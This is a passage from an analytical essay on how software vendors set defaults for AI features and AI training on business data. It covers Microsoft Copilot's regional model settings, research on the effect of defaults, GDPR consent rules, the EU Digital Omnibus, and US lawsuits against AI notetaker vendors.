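For each of these changes, Microsoft treats silence as acceptance once the notice period ends. Administrators had 30 days before the January change and 15 days in July. The Register reported the UK change 29 days before it was due. Microsoft posts the notices in the Message Center, a bulletin board inside its administration website. In its notice about Word, Microsoft advises administrators to tell their security, compliance and helpdesk teams, but does not mention the employees or clients whose data is involved. Notice also varies by region. Microsoft automatically tells administrators in the UK and the European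 Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) when its list of subprocessors changes, while Copilot customers elsewhere have to sign up for these updates.

An administrator who wants a setting to stay off may have to act even though it is already off. In July, the OpenAI setting started as disabled, but it stayed that way only if an administrator selected "No users". Everywan describes the untouched Claude setting in Spanish tenants as "No users", which is also what an administrator would select to refuse. An administrator who saw those words in June and changed nothing could reasonably believe the setting would stay off, but would still get Claude in December.

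Suppose the engineering firm has a UK tenant from before March 2026, received these notices and never opened the page. It would have had Claude in Excel and PowerPoint from May, its data could have gone to OpenAI's servers from July, and Claude would reach the rest of Copilot in December. Who may process the Leeds memo would change three times in about seven months without anyone at the firm deciding on it.

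### Why the defaults differed

The simplest explanation is that legal risk makes Microsoft slower to turn on a feature where doing so could conflict with a promise or a rule. Office365ITPros suggested in December 2025 that Microsoft left Claude off in Europe because Anthropic processed data in the United States. Later events fit this explanation. According to Jain, the models that OpenAI runs fall within the boundary, and they came on in Europe in July while Claude stayed off. Claude's default will change in the EU at about the time its processing moves inside the boundary.

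Limits in Microsoft's contract coverage also explain why some models are off by default everywhere. Anthropic requires data retention for its most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, and Microsoft's agreement does not cover the data Anthropic keeps. Claude was also off by default for everyone in September 2025, when Microsoft's terms did not apply to it.

Other decisions fit less well. Microsoft turned on the May setting even though Claude's processing in Excel and PowerPoint happened outside the boundary. In April, it introduced flex routing, which lets Copilot run models outside the boundary during peak demand. itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA* says this is on by default from 17 April, though schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* adds that it might be off for large businesses, schools and public bodies. If Constantin's report is right, the UK default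 will change without any change in where the data goes.

The promise behind the boundary is also mostly self-imposed. Lamanna describes it as going beyond what regulation requires, and Microsoft decides which exceptions to list. The case therefore supports a modest version of the contract account, in which Microsoft's promises to a region affect the default it chooses there, but Microsoft can also add an exception and turn the feature on.

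### Microsoft's case for turning the models on

Microsoft argues that customers get a wider choice of models without giving up protection. Lamanna writes that the best model for a task can change, so a firm gains from having several in one service with the same security rules and an administrator in control. Leaving the setting off disables the features that depend on Claude, and employees cannot switch it on themselves. An employee who would benefit from those features may go without them because the administrator never looks at the settings page.

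Some independent practitioners largely agree. A writer at Office365ITPros liked Claude's results in the Researcher agent and planned to enable it immediately. Everywan criticises firms for not reviewing these settings, but it prefers the subprocessor arrangement to the earlier separate terms and does not routinely advise clients to turn Claude off.

This is a good argument for offering the models and bringing them under Microsoft's contract, but a weaker one for turning them on by default. From January, European customers had the same models under the same agreement, and their administrators could turn them on. Microsoft also has its own interest in adding Claude, which Berry notes reduces its dependence on OpenAI.

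### Counting the tenants that changed the setting

The comparison does not show how much Microsoft's defaults mattered, because that depends on how many administrators changed them. Microsoft's announcements of the changes to its defaults do not include that number. The company could probably provide it, because to carry out the December switch it has to distinguish tenants that made a selection from those that did not.

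Even with adoption figures, comparing regions would not isolate the effect of the default, because what Microsoft offered also differed by region. If Claude were on in a hypothetical 90% of American tenants and 20% of German ones, part of the gap would reflect that difference. A German firm that turned Claude on in the spring was letting data leave a boundary that Microsoft had promised to maintain, while Microsoft had made no such promise to American firms.

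The December switch allows a better test, because the same tenants will have had both defaults. The share of tenants with Claude on across Copilot before the switch gives *p*(off), and the share some months later gives *p*(on). In the EU and EFTA, the location of processing changes at about the same time as the default, so some firms that objected to American processing may drop their objection. In the UK, according to Constantin, the data goes to the United States both before and after the switch, so the default is the main difference. The first count should predate the November announcement, because administrators who wanted Claude had little reason to turn it on by hand once Microsoft had promised to do so. A later count would overstate the default's effect.

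## Experiments on whether people change defaults

Microsoft has not published *p*(on) and *p*(off) for its Claude setting, but researchers have measured these two shares for pension plans, organ donor registers, cookie notices, electricity tariffs and hospital software. Most of the studies follow individuals, though some cover businesses and trained professionals. None observed an administrator configuring an AI product, so applying their results to business data requires some judgement about how similar the decisions are.

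### A worked example with 1,000 customers

Suppose a vendor has 1,000 customers, and 10% of them will change the setting that controls whether their data is used for AI training, whichever default they are given. Then 900 customers contribute their data if the default is on, and 100 if it is off. The gap shrinks as the share of customers who change the setting rises toward 50%.

| Share who change the setting | Contributing if the default is on | Contributing if the default is off | Gap |
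|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 100 | 800 |
| 25% | 750 | 250 | 500 |
| 40% | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 0 |

If a share *c* of the 1,000 customers change the setting, the gap is 1,000 × (1 − 2*c*). The claim about defaults holds only if the gap exceeds 500, half of all customers, so in this example it fails if a quarter or more of them change the setting.

Real customers may be more willing to change a setting in one direction than the other, so a low opt-out rate alone is weak evidence that the default has a large effect. If 10% would opt out under one default and 60% would opt in under the other, the default raises participation by only 30 percentage points, from 60% to 90%.

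### Pensions and organ donation

In 2001, Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea published a study of an American company that had begun enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, while still letting them leave. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) reports that employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default. The choice affected their own pay, so people can keep a default even when the stakes are not small.

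Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's 2003 work on organ donation is probably the best-known evidence on defaults. In an online experiment, they asked 161 people to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be a donor. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when they had to opt out, so the default determined the answer for about 40% of participants. A third group had to choose without any default, and 79% of them agreed. Most people were apparently willing to donate, but many of them did not do so when they had to opt in. Likewise, a firm that leaves an AI setting off might have agreed to turn it on if someone had asked.

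Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries and found that 4% to 28% of people were registered organ donors in the opt-in countries, and 86% to nearly 100% in the opt-out countries. To change from the default, people had to fill in forms, make phone calls or send letters. The countries also differed in other ways that could affect registration.

Actual donations differed much less. After adjusting for factors such as religion and transplant facilities, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. *Does changing defaults save lives* (2019) describes presumed consent as one factor among many and urges governments to invest in the hospital services that transplants require. Similarly, a tenant with Claude turned on may send Anthropic very little data if its employees rarely use the features that call on Claude.

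### Cookie notices

Decisions about cookies, the small files websites use to track visitors, are closer to the subject because they concern data. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Utz, Degeling and colleagues tested different cookie notices on 82,890 visitors to a German shopping site. In one of three experiments, some visitors saw a list of purposes or companies with every box already ticked, and others saw the same list with the boxes empty. About 30% of mobile users and 10% of desktop users accepted everything when the boxes were ticked, compared with fewer than 0.1% of users when they were empty.

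Many visitors ignored the consent notice. Among those who responded to the list of purposes by accepting or refusing everything, 83.55% accepted when the boxes started ticked and 0.16% when they started empty. Utz and colleagues checked this against 3 million records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to websites. Across 2,000 sites, the figures were 98.84% and 5.59%. The website owners had chosen the designs, so visitors to the two kinds of site may have differed, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

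The researchers did not count visitors who ignored the cookie notice as accepting cookies, but an administrator who ignores a setting gets whatever the vendor preset. The 30% figure may therefore understate how many people would keep a default that applies without a click.

Some visitors who left the boxes unticked also seem to have been willing to accept cookies. When a notice offered simple buttons to accept or decline, a considerable number of people accepted, even when neither button was highlighted. Utz and colleagues suggest that people who do not much mind cookies will not make an effort to enable them. Or the detailed lists may have made visitors warier. The median visitor took only seven or eight seconds to submit a decision on the detailed notices. Of 61 people who answered a survey after clicking a notice, 44 said they had clicked because it annoyed them.

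A smaller experiment tested how making refusal harder affects consent. Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, built a browser extension that inserted consent notices into web pages and tried eight designs on 40 participants. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Putting more detailed controls on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. The exact figures are uncertain with so few participants, but the obstacle was also much smaller than Slack's requirement to opt out by email.

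### The dispute over publication bias

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 datasets, covering 73,675 people, that compared opt-in with opt-out defaults. The average effect, measured by Cohen's *d*, was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. In the studies with a yes-or-no choice, the opt-out default raised uptake by about 27 percentage points, which would be about 270 more people in a group of 1,000 customers.

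However, the average effect does not reliably predict the effect in a particular setting. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect, and two showed the opposite effect. About 98% of the variation between results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. Defaults had larger effects on consumer decisions and smaller ones on environmental decisions.

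Journals may also have published successful experiments and left out failed ones, a problem known as publication bias. Mertens and colleagues (2022) analysed more than 200 publications on nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* and reduced the average to 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a decision, including defaults, they estimated 0.12, with a range from zero to 0.43, and called the evidence undecided.

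Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, also found averages near zero using three other corrections, but they made an exception for defaults. This exception is weaker support for defaults than it looks, because the only evidence they cited for it was the analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues, and one of the 2022 paper's co-authors was Goldstein, who also co-wrote the organ donation study.

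Jachimowicz and colleagues tested their own data for publication bias. They estimated that eight studies were missing, mostly ones with larger effects, and that including them would raise the average effect to 0.80. They urged caution because one of their tests is unreliable when results vary as much as these do. A separate analysis, *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, estimates the effect of defaults at 0.58, but from only 14 results and with a range of 0.17 to 1.00.

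Data Colada, a blog about research methods, argues that both the original average for nudges and the corrected ones are meaningless because the studies are too different to combine. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the models behind the corrections assume the true effects form a bell curve, spread evenly on both sides of the average. Since few published studies report negative results, the models imply that many more went unpublished. The same data would also fit if most nudges did little, a few did a lot, and hardly any backfired. Replication Index used a method that does not assume a bell curve and estimated an average of 0.37 for the positive results, with a range of 0.14 to 0.60.

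In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that they never showed that all nudges fail, and that they would now call their paper "No Overall Evidence". They still think people should have much less confidence in nudges, since they estimate that only 21.5% of the effects in academic studies are larger than 0.3.

Government trials suggest that journal articles overstate the effects of nudges. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the complete records of two units that test nudges for public bodies in the United States. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that the nudges in those trials raised uptake by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. These averages cover many kinds of nudges, not just defaults.

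The average effect of defaults may therefore be lower than 27 points. But publication bias mainly inflates modest effects in small samples, where chance can produce what looks like a real effect. It cannot easily explain a gap of more than 90 points across 3 million cookie records.

### Why an administrator might leave a setting alone

Johnson and Goldstein proposed three explanations for the effect of defaults: changing a default takes effort, people may take the default as a recommendation, and people may see the default as something they already have, so that changing it feels like a loss. Losses tend to weigh more heavily than equal gains (loss aversion).

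The evidence does not single out one explanation for why defaults affect choices. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger effects where the default seemed to carry a recommendation or to reflect the existing state of affairs, while effort did not help explain the differences. In the organ donation experiment, participants could change the answer with one click, yet the default still affected their choices. The cookie experiments do point to effort, because moving a button one page further away changed people's answers.

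Of the explanations for why people keep defaults, effort probably applies best to administrators. Clicking the switch is easy, but deciding whether to click it takes work. At the engineering firm, the administrator would have to notice Microsoft's message, find out what a subprocessor does, and ask whoever handles data protection, and perhaps the departments that might want Claude. The administrator does all of this work, but if nobody does it, the employee on sick leave bears some of the risk.

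An administrator could also reasonably treat a default as advice, since nobody can research hundreds of settings and a vendor usually knows its product better than its customers do. The advice is less trustworthy when the setting controls AI training, because the vendor gains from the data. Some people react against a default for that reason, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which preselecting an option made people less likely to choose it.

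Loss aversion should have little effect on whether firms opt out of AI training on their data, because a firm that opts out usually keeps the same features. It could matter more when Claude is on by default in Excel. Once colleagues have used it for six months, an administrator who turns it off takes away a tool they rely on and will get complaints. Such a default may become harder to reverse the longer it stays in place.

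All three explanations assume that the administrator knows about the setting. In the cookie study, 20 of the 49 survey respondents who had not touched the notice said they had not seen it, even though it was on the page. Administrators may not open Microsoft's Message Center for weeks. Only a survey of administrators could show how many knew about a setting and left it alone on purpose.

### Evidence from businesses and trained professionals

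The best evidence on organisations comes from two Swiss electricity suppliers, which together served about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses. They moved customers to renewable power, which cost slightly more, unless the customers opted out. University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* gives the results for small and medium-sized businesses.

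| Customers | On the conventional tariff before the change | On the conventional tariff after it | Gap due to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A, businesses | 97% | 23% | 74 points |
| Supplier A, households | 97% | 15% | 82 points |
| Supplier B, businesses | 99.3% | 15.3% | 84 points |
| Supplier B, households | 98.8% | 11% | about 88 points |

These gaps are far above one half. They also lasted, with 71% of supplier A's business customers still on the green tariff in the sixth year. The Swiss research programme NFP Energie notes that businesses had been expected to be more sensitive to price than households. Businesses were somewhat more likely to opt out, but most did not.

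Both suppliers redesigned their range of tariffs when they changed the default, so the default may not explain the whole gap. Electricity also works the same way on either tariff, and a business owner may like the idea of using renewable power. A firm deciding whether a vendor may train on its contracts has more to worry about than one choosing a tariff. Still, the study shows that businesses will keep paying a little extra for years rather than change a default.

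*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records* covers nine changes to the defaults in systems that clinicians use to order drugs and tests. All nine shifted what these trained professionals ordered. In one hospital study, researchers wanted staff to order a blood test called a platelet count after transfusions. Orders rose from 7% of patients to 59.4% when the default changed, and fell back to 7.5% when the researchers reversed it. The reversal makes a general trend an unlikely explanation for the rise of about 52 percentage points.

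The clinicians knew what the test was for, so expertise did not cancel the effect of the default. But three of the studies in the review were at serious risk of bias, and the clinicians' decisions differ from an administrator's. A clinician places many orders a day, often in a hurry, whereas an administrator can set a data policy once and take days or weeks to think about it.

Nouwens and colleagues also examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading consent tools, whose vendors let each site customise its notice. Only 11.8% of the sites met the minimum requirements that the researchers derived from European law. The operators were legally responsible for these notices, but many had notices that put them at legal risk. Some may have kept a design that the vendor supplied, and others may have chosen a non-compliant one because they wanted the advertising data, but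 the study's count does not distinguish between the two.

### Large firms

The main weakness of this evidence is that most of the experiments study individuals, and the Swiss figures cover only small and medium-sized businesses. A large firm is more likely to notice a setting and have a policy on it, because it has lawyers, security staff and a procurement department that may require a vendor to say whether it trains AI on the firm's data before anyone signs a contract.

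Even a few firms like this could matter a great deal. Suppose 50 of the vendor's 1,000 customers are large firms that hold 60% of all the data, and each of them reviews the training setting and refuses, while the other 950 customers never look at it. If the default is off, nobody contributes. If it is on, 95% of customers contribute, but the vendor gets only 40% of the data.

But procurement staff mostly examine a product when the firm buys it or renews the contract, and vendors can change defaults in between. An American firm that reviewed Microsoft 365 Copilot in the autumn of 2025 might have recorded Claude as off, and its lawyers would have learned of the January change only if an administrator had read the message and passed it on.

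## What the law accepts as consent

Most people keep default settings, but European law does not treat that as consent. The United States has no general rule, so its regulators and courts decide case by case. In both places, firms can often use personal data without consent, and much of the legal dispute over AI features is about when the law allows this.

### Silence and pre-ticked boxes

Article 7 of the GDPR adds conditions to the regulation's definition of consent. The organisation must be able to prove that the person agreed, must set the request apart from its other terms, and must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. A court deciding whether someone agreed freely must consider whether the organisation made a service conditional on consent to a use of data that the service does not need. The recitals, the explanatory text that opens the regulation, rule out "silence, pre-ticked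 boxes or inactivity" as consent.

In October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not valid consent. The case concerned an online prize draw run by Planet49, a German company. The draw showed entrants an already ticked box that allowed an analytics company to track their browsing with cookies, and anyone who objected had to untick it. A box left ticked doesn't show whether the person agreed, because they may never have read the text or noticed the box.

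The entrants in Planet49 were deciding about their own devices, whereas an administrator who leaves a training setting on is acting for a firm, and two companies can agree that continued use of a product counts as acceptance of its terms. The ruling therefore does not invalidate vendors' contracts with businesses. But neither the vendor nor the firm can treat an unchanged setting as consent from an employee on sick leave.

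A person must also be able to refuse and withdraw consent. Firms on Atlassian's Premium plan cannot stop the use of metadata, so that use needs another legal ground wherever the metadata counts as personal data.

The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, so they also apply to the engineering firm with the Leeds office. EU guidance and amendments issued since then do not bind British firms.

### Defaults that the customer has to fix

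Article 25 comes closest to a rule about default settings. By default, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for each specific purpose. The rule covers how much data the organisation collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps the data and who can open it. A SharePoint site open to all staff may breach the rule before any AI feature searches the site.

The duty in Article 25 falls on the controller, which is normally the customer, and the regulation only encourages software makers to help. Article 25 therefore does not generally forbid vendors from starting customers with training switched on. In guidelines from 2020, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, tells controllers that use off-the-shelf software to switch off any function that lacks a legal ground or does not fit their purposes. If an administrator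 never opens the settings page, the firm has not met its own duty, and it cannot excuse this by saying the vendor chose the setting. Because the duty is normally the customer's, Article 25 does not by itself explain why Microsoft left Claude off in Europe for most of 2026.

The rule is weakest for default settings, where it could do the most good. A vendor sets a default once for all its customers, and each customer then has to notice it and undo it.

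### When a vendor uses the data for itself

Article 28 lets a processor handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions and under a binding contract. The processor needs the controller's written authorisation to bring in a subprocessor. If that authorisation is general, like the one Atlassian's customers give, the processor must announce each change so that the controller can object.

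A vendor that decides for itself why and how to use the data becomes a controller for that use. It then needs its own legal ground and must inform the people concerned, whom it usually cannot contact. The customer must also be able to justify handing over the data. If the people have not consented, the customer has to check that the new purpose is compatible with the one for which it collected the data. It weighs how closely the two purposes are linked, its relationship with the people, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect them, and what safeguards exist.

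France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, published guidance on this situation in January 2022. Under it, a customer may let a processor reuse data only in writing and only after running the compatibility test on the particular use, so the customer cannot give blanket permission. The CNIL thought improving a cloud service might pass the test with suitable safeguards, but marketing to the people the data describes would have difficulty passing.

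A vendor can argue that the customer's configuration is an instruction, so the vendor improves its product on the customer's behalf. The wording of a contract cannot settle this, because under the board's guidelines a company's role depends on what it actually decides. When Atlassian learns from one firm's tasks in order to serve other firms, the purpose looks more like Atlassian's than the firm's. A vendor can also argue that data without identifying details is no longer personal and so falls outside the GDPR. This is the stronger defence where it is true, but it would not hold for the phrase about the Leeds welder.

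### Employees and legitimate interests

The engineering firm could ask its staff to agree to these uses. The board's 2020 guidelines on consent call this problematic, because employees can rarely refuse an employer without fearing the consequences. The board allows exceptions where employees can refuse without adverse consequences. In its example, a film crew is coming to an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building during filming.

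The firm has nothing comparable to offer the eleven people in the Leeds memo, and it will write the memo whatever they answer. It would also struggle to honour a refusal. If ten people agreed and one later withdrew, the firm would have to find and remove that person's details from every index, saved chat and dataset.

Firms therefore often rely on another of the GDPR's legal grounds, "legitimate interests". The firm must identify a lawful interest, show that it needs the data to pursue it, and weigh that interest against the rights and reasonable expectations of the people concerned. If someone objects, the firm must stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. This works much like an opt-out, whereas consent always requires people to opt in.

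In 2024, the Court of Justice accepted that a commercial interest could be legitimate, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. But the court doubted that the association needed to sell the details without first telling its members and asking their permission. A firm can more easily justify letting staff search its own files, because it is using its records to run its business.

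The memo's reference to sick leave complicates matters because Article 9 gives extra protection to sensitive data, including health data, and a firm cannot rely on legitimate interests alone to use it. Health data is a broad category. In a 2003 case, the Court of Justice applied it to a remark on a Swedish church volunteer's website that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time on medical grounds. Employment law gives a firm reasons to record sick leave, but those reasons do not obviously justify letting a vendor train on the record.

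### The European board's opinion on AI models

The board considered how these rules apply to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's regulator. It rejected, as a general rule, developers' argument that a trained model contains only numbers and so no personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it through ordinary questions. The assessment has to consider every method anyone is reasonably likely to use. Whether the GDPR applies to a trained model therefore depends partly on measuring that chance.

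The board accepted that legitimate interests can justify training. It discussed how developers could strengthen their case by masking personal details, leaving time between collecting data and using it, and letting people opt out unconditionally before training begins. The case depends largely on what people would expect. Someone who has used a chatbot might expect its developer to learn from the conversation, but the client in the Leeds memo has no dealings with Microsoft or Atlassian and is unlikely to expect anything of either company.

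If a developer trained a model unlawfully, a firm that later uses the model should appropriately check how it was made. If the finished model is truly anonymous, the earlier breach does not make the firm's use of it unlawful. National regulators can order remedies that go as far as erasing the model.

The board did not analyse sensitive data or the compatibility test in its opinion, and both issues would arise if a vendor trained on a business file such as a personnel memo.

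### The Digital Omnibus

EU lawmakers may soon settle part of this argument in developers' favour. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. According to EAIF (2026), an industry group, companies would still have to balance interests, keep data to a minimum and honour an unconditional right to object. Another clause would have made an exception for sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI training, such as the line about sick leave.

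National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, initially rejected Article 88c in their compromise text of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe (2026) noted that this went further than the EU's data protection authorities, which had supported the clause if it came with safeguards. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) still argued for both clauses in June.

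On 21 October, the governments reversed course and agreed a position that allows companies to develop and operate AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that many developers already rely on this ground, so the main effect would be to end the legal doubt about it. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments kept the GDPR's definition of personal data. The Commission had wanted to narrow it so that the GDPR covered only organisations able to re-identify the people in the data. That change would have benefited vendors that train on data without names.

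In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls the October agreement a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Rudl observes that the same package protects companies' trade secrets while releasing personal data for AI training (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

None of this is law yet, because the governments still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its position in February 2027. In early October, Parliament's political groups were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026). The AI part of the Omnibus, which postponed deadlines in the EU's AI Act, is a separate law that took effect in July.

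If the October text became law, a vendor could more easily justify training on business files to a regulator. The vendor would still need its customer's permission wherever its contract limits it to the customer's instructions. The people named in the files would have a right to object, but they could use that right only if they learned of the training.

### American regulators and changed terms

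No general US law requires companies to get consent before using personal data. Federal law covers particular fields, such as health, and state privacy laws mostly let people refuse certain uses, such as the sale of their data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices, so it often judges companies by their own promises.

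In January 2024, the FTC warned companies that sell access to AI models that it could take action if they broke promises to their customers, including promises not to train on customer data. A month later, it warned that adopting looser data practices, such as AI training, may be unfair or deceptive if a company discloses the change only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms (quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, *FTC warns quietly changing privacy policies may be an unfair or deceptive*, 2024). The agency cited its case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading course. The FTC had charged it with changing its privacy policy to share customers' data with other companies, without telling the customers or getting their consent.

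The FTC's warning about surreptitious, retroactive changes is narrow. Atlassian and GitHub each announced their 2026 changes weeks or months ahead and applied them from a stated date, so the changes were not surreptitious and mostly not retroactive. A company can therefore follow the FTC's advice and still treat silence as agreement.

A company that describes a default misleadingly can face enforcement. In 2021, the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. According to the FTC, only users in the EU and three American states had that choice. For everyone else, the feature was on by default and, until 2019, could not be turned off. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the models it had built from users' photos, which goes beyond deleting the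 data.

The FTC's 2024 posts never had the force of law, and the agency has since changed direction. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* reports that it removed at least three AI posts written by Lina Khan's staff when she chaired the agency. Proskauer's *FTC Focus*, a law firm's review of the first half of 2026, describes a commission with a more restrained view of its authority. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices remains, but private lawsuits now test AI defaults more directly.

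### Lawsuits over AI features

Most of the suits rely on wiretap laws, which legislators wrote to stop people listening in on telephone calls. Federal law generally allows someone to record a conversation if one party agrees, but California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires everyone's agreement to record a confidential one.

The best-known case concerns Otter.ai, whose software joins online meetings and transcribes them. In February 2025, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, took part in a Zoom meeting where someone else was using the software. In *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), he alleges that Otter's setting for notifying participants before a meeting was off by default, and that the company trained its models on transcripts of what they said. Otter's privacy policy, like Atlassian's terms, made account holders responsible for having "the necessary permissions" from co-workers, friends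 and others.

Otter argued that it only provides a service at the account holder's direction. In August 2026, the court allowed the main claims to proceed. According to Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026), it found that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept conversations and used them for its own commercial purposes, including building models. If Otter did this, it could be an outside eavesdropper. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the computer-hacking claims but let the plaintiffs revise them. The court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

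The ruling resembles Article 28 of the GDPR. Under both, a vendor that works only for its customer shares the customer's legal position, and a vendor that uses the data for itself needs its own justification. In applying this test, some American judges ask whether the vendor actually uses the conversations for itself, and others ask whether it is able to. A court took the second approach in a case against ConverseNow, whose software answers telephone orders for Domino's, although the caller had also alleged actual use, according to WSGR Data Advisor. Holland & Knight (2026) finds rulings in favour of both sides and no clear rule yet. Leaving training off by default helps protect the vendor if the test is actual use, but may make little difference if ability is enough.

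*The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes three of the other suits in the table below.

| Defendant | What the plaintiffs allege | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Otter.ai | No advance notice to participants by default; training on transcripts | Main wiretap and biometric claims proceeding |
| Granola, another meeting notetaker | No visible sign of the software in the meeting; training by default on some plans | Pending since July 2026 |
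| SoundHound, which answers calls for the restaurant chain Chipotle | Caller told of a recording, but not of an AI company that keeps the call to improve its models | Pending in a California state court |
| Google | Gemini, its AI, switched on by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet | Dismissed in July 2026; plaintiffs have filed a new version |
| Figma, which makes design software | Training on customers' designs without permission | Sent to private arbitration in May 2026 |

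The Google case is the most direct challenge to a default. The plaintiffs allege that Gemini was opt-in until Google switched it on for everyone. According to National Law Review, they also allege that the settings page still began with the words "When you turn this setting on, you agree". The judge dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not identified any of their data that Gemini had used. Wen adds that they could not seek an order against future harm either, since they could remove the risk by disabling the feature. Being able to turn Gemini off therefore counted against these plaintiffs, although being able to untick the box did not help the company in Planet49.

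In the lawsuit against Figma, the company denied training on customer data without explicit authorisation, but the court did not rule on that dispute. The plaintiff had accepted Figma's terms of service, under which an arbitrator decides whether the claim belongs in court, as Bloomberg Law's *Startup Founder Must Arbitrate AI Training Claims Against Figma* (2026) reports. Someone like Brewer, who never signed up with the vendor, has accepted no such clause, so in the United States people outside the contract may have an easier route to court than the customers who signed it. American courts may also accept a published privacy policy as evidence of consent early in a case, according to Inside Class Actions' *Wiretapping Suit Meets Triple Defeat* (2026).

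### Doubts about consent itself

Some scholars doubt that stricter consent rules would help. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), the law professor Daniel Solove argues that people cannot protect their privacy by making one decision at a time. Few people read privacy notices, and those who do often misjudge the risks. Even a careful, well-informed person would face too many organisations to assess. In 2008, Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor estimated that an American internet user would need about 200 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every site they visited. Pieces of information that seemed harmless when released can also cause harm when combined.

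In *Murky Consent* (2024), Solove proposes that the law should treat most consent to data use as partly a fiction and give it less power. Consent would then permit only limited uses, and companies would still owe duties to the people concerned, such as not defeating their reasonable expectations. Solove would keep consent because abolishing it would leave governments to make people's choices for them.

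Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum, who study the ethics of information technology, describe two more problems with consent in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent* (2014). First, a notice short enough for people to read leaves out details that matter. Second, data from the few people who agree can reveal facts about the many who do not, which they call the tyranny of the minority. If enough maintenance firms let a vendor train on their files, the model may learn what buildings of a certain size usually pay, including buildings whose owners refused.

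Businesses mainly reply that a contract needs valid authority, not the consent of every person whose details it touches. Firms have long shown letters to accountants, lawyers and typists without asking the people who wrote them. A company can act only through people with authority to bind it, and it could not function if everyone mentioned in its files had a veto. Google made a version of this argument when callers to the telephone company Verizon sued over Google's call centre software. It said that a party to a conversation may use another company's tools to record or analyse the conversation. In 2024, the judge dismissed the case because Google had acted as Verizon's agent, according to MediaPost's *Google Sued Over AI-Powered Assistant, Again*. After the plaintiffs revised their complaint and added callers to other businesses, the same judge ruled that Google had to face the claims.

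### A client named in the file

Suppose the client in the Leeds memo is a landlord who owns two buildings in her own name. The price she pays for maintenance is then her personal data. If the client were a company, the GDPR would not cover the price, though it would cover the name of the company's contact person. To protect the price, the company would have to rely on a confidentiality clause or trade secret law.

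When a colleague uses Copilot to look up the price, the argument from authority is strong. The firm collected the figure to do the work and bill for it, and employees who need it may search for it. Asking the landlord to consent to each search tool would add little. She deals with many suppliers, each with its own list of software, and would probably sign without reading, as Solove predicts. Much the same is true when Microsoft brings in Anthropic to process the question, since the firm has authorised this and Microsoft's agreement still applies. The firm owes the landlord information about who receives her data, but she will usually get only a line about IT providers in its privacy notice.

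Authority is a weaker justification if a vendor trains a shared model on the memo. The firm can pass on only the permission it has, and it has the price so that it can maintain her buildings. Helping a software company serve thousands of other businesses has little to do with that purpose, and she would not expect it. Her confidentiality clause, if she has one, may forbid this use. In Europe, the vendor could claim a legitimate interest, but her right to object is of little use if nobody tells her about the training.

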